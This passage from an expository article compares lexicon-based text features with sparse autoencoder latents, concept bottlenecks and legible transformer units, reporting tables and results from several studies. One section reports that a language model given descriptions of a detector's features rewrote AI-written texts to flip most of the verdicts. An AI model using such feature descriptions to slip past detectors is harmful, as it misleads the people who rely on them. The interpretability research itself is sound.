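Even the exact word order may not be enough to detect irony. "What lovely weather" can be sincere on a sunny day and ironic in a storm. A lexicon can list markers that some writers add, such as a rolling-eyes emoji, but it will still miss irony that isn't marked. In Keeman's story of the empty college fund, an entry for "phone" would not distinguish the story from its neutral version, because both mention a phone.

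These limits come from using the word or short phrase as the unit, but people can also specify features of larger units. A rule can label the clause after "because" as the reason, but a program must then find where the clause ends, and the trained parsers that do this make mistakes. For the bug, a programmer can write a test that requires an answer of 8 when the price is 10 and the discount is 2. The test is as explicit as any word list, and it catches the reversed subtraction because it checks the code's output instead of its symbols.

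## What happens when the two kinds of feature are compared or combined?

Lexicons miss word order, most irony and any unlisted word, and latents come without definitions. Testing both kinds of feature on the same task would show how much each weakness matters, but direct tests of sparse autoencoder features against LIWC or a similar lexicon are rare. The closest recent studies compare latents with lists of political phrases or with counts of grammatical features. A broad test of lexicons against learned features dates from 2015, eight years before sparse autoencoders became common in research on language models.

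### Word vectors made only of lexicon entries

In *Non-distributional Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui and Dyer (2015) built word vectors without any training text. Each position in a vector is 1 if the word has a particular property recorded in a lexicon and 0 if it does not. The vector for "love", for example, has a 1 for positive sentiment, the colour pink, verbs and WordNet's broad class of feelings. Of these, the vector for "hate" shares only the 1s for verbs and feelings.

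| Source | Words | Features |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet relations | 10,794 | 92,117 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 35,693 | 75,972 |
| FrameNet | 9,462 | 4,221 |
| Broad WordNet classes | 71,836 | 54 |
| Parts of speech | 35,606 | 20 |
| Connotation | 76,134 | 12 |
| Colour associations | 14,182 | 12 |
| Emotion and sentiment | 6,468 | 10 |
| **All sources** | **119,257** | **172,418** |

The average word has only 34 of these features, so more than 99.9% of its vector is zero. About 97% of the features come from the first two rows, which cover relations between words, such as "is a synonym of *love*". Categories like those in LIWC are a tiny part of the total, and only about 5% of the words appear in the emotion and sentiment lexicons.

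Faruqui and Dyer compared these vectors with three kinds of learned vectors, including Skip-Gram vectors trained on 300 billion words. Three of the five tests compare the similarity of two words' vectors with human ratings. The fourth uses the average of the word vectors in a sentence from a film review to predict whether the sentence is positive. The task in the fifth is to predict how a three-word phrase divides, as in "local (phone company)" and "(blood pressure) medicine". The scores are rank correlations for the first three tests and percentages correct for the other two.

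| Test | Skip-Gram | Best of three learned | Lexicon | Lexicon, compressed | Skip-Gram and lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WS-353 similarity | 65.6 | 67.3 | 44.6 | 45.4 | 67.1 |
| RG-65 similarity | 72.8 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 80.5 |
| SimLex similarity | 43.6 | 49.6 | 56.6 | 57.8 | 55.5 |
| Film reviews | 81.5 | 81.5 | 79.4 | 75.4 | 82.4 |
| Phrase structure | 80.1 | 80.1 | 83.3 | 76.2 | 82.8 |

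The results on WS-353 and SimLex are probably opposite because the raters judged different things. In WS-353, words that merely go together, such as "cup" and "coffee", can get high ratings, and learned vectors capture such links because the words appear near each other in text. SimLex raters judged how alike two words are, which is close to what a thesaurus records. The film review result is nearly a tie, since 2.1 percentage points is about 38 of the 1,821 test sentences.

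Vectors made by joining the two kinds end to end beat Skip-Gram vectors on all five tests, so the lexicons contained information that the learned vectors lacked. But the joined vectors did slightly worse than the lexicon vectors alone on SimLex and phrase structure, so adding features does not always help.

Compressing the 172,418 features into 300 numbers made each number a mixture of many features. Scores fell by about 11 points on RG-65 and 7 on phrase structure, and people could no longer interpret the individual numbers. In the same year, *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) turned learned vectors into longer ones that were more than 90% zeros, and people found the new dimensions easier to interpret than the old. The method is a forerunner of sparse autoencoders, but it worked with one vector per word. Neither study can show how lexicons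 compare with a language model's activations, which change with the sentence.

### Phrase lists and latents on the same speeches

Movva, Peng and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), looked for properties of text that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks. Their method has four steps:

1. Turn each text into a single embedding and train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings.
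2. Select the latents that best predict the outcome, using a regression that sets most weights to zero.
3. Show GPT-4o some texts on which a latent fires strongly and some on which it fires weakly, and have it describe the difference, for example as "mentions being surprised or shocked".
4. Have a smaller language model judge which new texts fit each description, and test whether these judgements predict the outcome.

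Step 4 uses only the description, so an inferred feature has become a specified one, although applying it still requires a language model.

Movva and colleagues compared their method with an explicit list of phrases on speeches from the US Congress. Gentzkow and colleagues had earlier identified 300 phrases of two or three words that mark speakers as Republicans or Democrats. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 descriptions found through the autoencoder raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of them still helped to predict the party when the regression included the phrase counts.

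One of the listed phrases is "oil companies", which Democrats used more often. The list does not show whether they were praising or attacking the companies, whereas the corresponding description specifies criticism of the oil industry. But a language model read each passage to judge whether the description fitted, and counting phrases requires no such judgment. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain comes from better features and how much comes from using a language model to detect them.

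The comparison with emotion lexicons is only qualitative. Researchers using word lists had found that negative words in headlines increase clicks and positive words reduce them. Movva and colleagues found narrower patterns in the same direction. Headlines about embarrassing situations or offensive behaviour got more clicks, and headlines about projects that help a community got fewer. Movva and colleagues did not score the word lists on the same headlines.

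They made numerical comparisons only with three other automatic methods. Across three datasets, 45 of their 60 descriptions were statistically significant predictors of the outcome in new texts, compared with 20 to 24 for the other methods. Gallifant and colleagues compared latents with weighted word counts, which have no categories, so their comparison does not test a lexicon either.

### What a large set of latents adds

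In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used about 61,500 labelled latents from Llama 3.3 70B as a ready-made list of properties. They recorded which latents fired anywhere in each text, and could then look for pairs of properties that occur together unexpectedly often. The latents give about 1.9 billion pairs to check, compared with 2,016 for a lexicon with 64 categories.

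They measured each pair with a score that is 1 when two properties always occur together and 0 when they are independent:

NPMI = ln(p₁₂ / p₁p₂) / (−ln p₁₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of texts with each property, and p₁₂ is the share with both. Suppose 1% of texts are in Croatian and 3% contain many emojis, including all the Croatian ones. The score is then ln(0.01/0.0003) / (−ln 0.01), or about 0.76. The researchers ignored pairs of latents whose labels had similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet", because their connection is obvious.

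One test mixed ten artificial texts with an odd combination, such as Croatian with emojis, into 990 ordinary ones. The latents revealed these combinations. A language model that read the texts and listed correlations found or missed them depending on the order of the texts. Someone using lexicons would have needed to already have both a Croatian list and an emoji list to find the same pair. Latents allow a larger search, but people have to sift through many more candidates.

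Latents can also distinguish uses of a word by the sentence around it. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) searched for kinds of text on which one language model predicts words better than another. One feature they found is the conditional "were", as in "if you were". A lexicon entry for "were" would also count the past tense, and even an entry for the whole phrase would wrongly match "if you were there yesterday, you saw it".

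A latent's dependence on context makes it harder to check than a lexicon entry. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, had five PhD students use latents to explore a classifier of news articles. Some latents had no clear interpretation. Others fired on a short excerpt within its article but might not fire when a user typed it in alone, because words outside the excerpt had affected the activation.

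### Controlling for what is already known

In the Congress experiment, Movva and colleagues also included the phrase counts in the regression to test whether a description added anything to what the phrases already predicted. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends this idea to other variables the researcher specifies, and includes them when selecting the latents instead of checking for overlap afterwards.

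A researcher can put features already known to matter into a regression and use the autoencoder to find candidates for what else predicts the outcome. Suppose that long restaurant reviews tend to give low ratings, and that one latent fires mainly on long reviews. The latent seems to explain the ratings until the researcher adds length to the regression. It then gets a weight only if it predicts ratings among reviews of similar length.

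Other studies give a model both kinds of feature and learn their weights in training. *FACET* joins 65 LIWC numbers and 10 NRC scores for each person with a text embedding. It rescales each number using its average and spread among the people in the training set, so that a common category such as pronouns does not dominate only because its percentages are larger. The embedding's dimensions are not latents, so they have no names. Combining languages is also a problem, because the English and Chinese versions of LIWC have different categories and coverage. Partly for this reason, *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* compares predictions only within one collection of texts at a time.

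### Detecting AI-written text

The fullest recent comparison of specified features and latents is in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect AI-written text using latents from four layers of Gemma-2-2B. They described and scored the latents much as OpenAI had done for neurons, and kept only those whose predicted and actual activation strengths had a rank correlation of at least 0.7.

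The specified features came from gram2vec, a program that counts more than 930 properties, including punctuation, parts of speech, function words, transition words and emojis. Some of these are counted using word lists, but others depend on a trained parser. Both sets of features were used as inputs to the same kind of sparse logistic regression. The table gives AUCs for detectors trained on texts from 41 language models and from people. "Adapted latents" come from autoencoders that were trained further on those texts.

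| Test texts | gram2vec | Fine-tuned Gemma | Original latents | Adapted latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training texts | 0.819 | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.969 |
| COLING, first new set | 0.801 | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.968 |
| COLING, second new set | 0.777 | 0.856 | 0.882 | 0.953 |
| RAID | 0.775 | 0.936 | 0.930 | 0.945 |

The latents beat the specified features by a wide margin on every test set. The adapted latents also beat the fine-tuned model on all three new sets. On the second new set, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, gram2vec caught 34% of the AI-written texts, the fine-tuned model 53% and the adapted latents 89%. All of this evidence comes from one language model, and the classifier had many more latents than gram2vec features to choose from.

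On academic peer reviews, by contrast, there was almost no room for improvement, because detectors with either gram2vec features or latents had an AUC that rounded to 1.00. Two latents show why the task was so easy. One fires on the word "thorough" and was active in 79,708 reviews by Llama but only 9,606 by people. The other fires on "see" when it directs the reader elsewhere, and was active in 42,744 human reviews but only 755 AI-written ones.

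A lexicon could contain "thorough", and a pattern could catch most uses of "see" as a direction. The autoencoder helped by identifying which words to list. In an informal test, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some of the descriptions into search patterns. About half of the patterns matched their latents almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.995. The others tended to match too much because the descriptions left out conditions. For instance, a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello" could be described as "the word Tom" if every example contained both words.

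Readable features also help people who want to fool detectors. When a language model rewrote AI-written texts with a plain instruction to sound more human, at most 8.7% of the verdicts changed. When it also received descriptions of the features that had marked the text as AI-written, 60 to 100% of the verdicts changed after three rounds. This is good evidence that the descriptions cover most of what the detectors rely on.

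### Models with named concepts built in

In these studies, the names come after training. A concept bottleneck reverses the order. Its designers choose a list of concepts in advance and train the model to compute a score for each, and the final answer depends only on those scores:

text → (c₁, c₂, …, cₘ) → answer

Koh and colleagues described this design in 2020 for images, and others have since adapted it to language models. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a bottleneck for assessing patients would have scores that a person can correct, which might include grief, pain and poor sleep. If it gave the nurse's note that began "Sleep not bad this week" a score of 0.9 for poor sleep, someone could see the mistake, set the score to 0 and find out how the assessment changes.

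A lexicon's makers write down both a category and the rule for matching it, whereas a concept bottleneck's designers write down only the category and training determines the rule. In several of the systems that Movva and colleagues review, a language model rather than a person proposes the concepts.

A concept bottleneck can lower accuracy because the model's answer cannot use information that the concepts leave out. Twenty yes-or-no concepts allow about a million combinations, but if none of them concerns food poisoning, two restaurant reviews that differ only in whether they mention it get the same predicted rating. In a model that writes text, a few dozen concepts are far too few to determine the next word, so the model also needs unnamed units. The named concepts then no longer account for everything it does.

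NLParam, one of the methods Movva and colleagues tested, is a bottleneck of this kind for prediction. It trains a small layer to predict the outcome, has a language model name each unit, and keeps a name only if judging the texts by it improves the prediction. With 20 concepts, it accounted for 58% of the variance in restaurant ratings, compared with 76% for descriptions found through the autoencoder. The comparison slightly favours the autoencoder because NLParam was too expensive to run on more than 20,000 of the 200,000 training reviews.

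How much does the naming itself cost? Movva and colleagues proved a limit. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a feature, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

|S(description) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − q) / p

Here q is the precision or the recall of the description in predicting when the latent activates, whichever is smaller. p is the share of texts that do not activate the latent or the share that lack the described property, whichever is smaller, and is close to 1 for rare features.

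If q is 0.8 and p is 0.95, the limit is 0.21. If a latent has a difference of 0.30, its description must then have a difference of at least 0.09. The largest difference for any description in the headline data was 0.26, so this lower bound is too weak to replace a test on new texts.

Replacing 20 latents with their descriptions lowered the share of variance explained in restaurant ratings by six percentage points, but caused no loss on the speeches. The choice of description mattered more. Movva and colleagues wrote ten descriptions for each of the 20 restaurant latents. The set with the most accurate description of each latent explained 76% of the variance, and the set with the least accurate explained 61%.

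### When a concept score carries something else

A bottleneck can also be too accurate, because training that rewards the final answer may lead the concept scores to carry useful information that their names do not mention. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a model has scores for negative emotion and sadness, every negative text in the training data is sad, and the correct answer depends partly on whether the text is in French. One of the two scores may then come to carry information about the language as well.

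| Text | Negative emotion | Sadness | 10 × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad, French | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Sad, English | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Neutral, French | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral, English | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both scores classify every text correctly, so an accuracy test would not detect a problem. But the difference between the scores also indicates the text's language, and the last layer only has to multiply that difference by ten to recover it. Correcting the sadness score from 0.8 to 0 would therefore also change the model's estimate of the language.

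Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the leak in this example, but it also discards real differences in strength, which may lower accuracy. Another remedy is to train the concept scores first, without using the final answer, and then keep them fixed. Training for the final answer then can't add extra information to the scores, but fractional scores can still carry some by accident.

The AI-text detectors face a similar risk, although the latents they use got their names after training. A rank correlation of 0.7 between a latent's actual strength and the strength predicted from its description leaves about half of the variance in the ranks unexplained (0.7² = 0.49). The classifier receives the actual strength, including the part that the description misses.

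Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time, then compared the change in the detector's score with the importance the classifier assigned to that feature. For the retained latents, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.8 on peer reviews, but only 0.41 to 0.62 on the more varied COLING texts. This suggests that a list of named features explains the detector's output less reliably on varied texts, although some of the shortfall could come from rewrites that changed more than the intended feature.

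### Readable units without a list of names

It is also possible to make a model's units easier to read without deciding in advance what they should mean. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, replaced the usual neurons of a small language model with units that work like set operations. The model first computes pairs of values A and B, each between 0 and 1, which Oskin calls operands. It then combines each pair in two ways:

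A and B: A × B

A and not B: A × (1 − B)

If A is 0.9 for "French" and B is 0.8 for "sad", the first unit has the value 0.72 and the second 0.18. Training determines what A and B respond to, so the designer specifies only the form of the operation.

Values near 0.5 would be hard to read as yes or no, so Oskin added a penalty on v(1 − v) for each operand value v. This is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. On its own, the penalty ruined the model. Only 2% of the operands in the MLP blocks remained useful detectors, and most of the others were stuck at one value whatever the input. The reason is that the average penalty equals

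μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the operand's average value. An operand that is 1 on a tenth of tokens and 0 elsewhere has μ(1 − μ) = 0.09 and a variance of 0.09, so its penalty is zero. An operand that is always 1 also has a penalty of zero, and is easier for training to reach. Oskin therefore added a second penalty for operands that hardly vary. He also let each unit blend its set operation with an ordinary neuron's function, with a cost for relying on the latter.

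In the resulting model, 78% of the MLP operands were both crisp and contextual. An operand is crisp if more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1, and contextual if its variance is at least 0.003. The model predicted text about as well as an ordinary one of the same size. But it has only 125 million parameters, Oskin trained each version once, and the 78% figure can change by tens of percentage points during training because many operands lie very close to the variance threshold.

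The operands are easier to detect than to name. Oskin checked whether the vocabulary tokens each one promotes form a recognisable category. They did for 38.7% of the operands, or about half of the crisp and contextual ones. Middle layers represent information in a different orientation from the output vocabulary, so he also used a learned translation for each layer, which raised the share to 65.3%.

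Word-based names therefore seem to cover only part of what such a model registers, even when its units are unusually clean. However, the test is limited because it examines what a unit promotes, whereas "crisp and contextual" describes how its operands respond to the input. One group of units fires at clause and sentence boundaries, on words such as "But", "If" and "When", yet promotes no recognisable set of tokens. "Clause boundary" is a good name for what these units detect, but it describes sentence structure, so a list of the promoted words would not have suggested it.

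The properties easiest to find in single units were also the easiest to specify. At one of the last layers, one unit detected line breaks perfectly, and another detected digits with an AUC of 0.97. The model represented more abstract properties across many units. After the "A and B" units were removed from the first layer, restoring only four directions of their output recovered 95% of their effect. Near the end of the model, the same test required about 256 directions.

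Oskin's design also lets someone install a specified feature. He set operand A of one unit to detect "king" and operand B to detect "France", using the average difference between activations with and without each concept. The unit for "A and B" reached 0.35 on texts that mentioned both and stayed at 0 on the others. The combination is defined exactly, but the two operands are still estimated from examples.

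Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, use free text instead of a fixed list of named features. A language model describes an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The description can express "grief over a brother, shown through a habit at dinner" without a dedicated latent or lexicon entry. But it can also contain invented details, because a partly false description can still produce a good reconstruction. For example, replacing the brother with a sister might change the rebuilt activation very little. Readers can check such a detail against the input text, but testing a claim about what the model inferred or intends requires a separate experiment.
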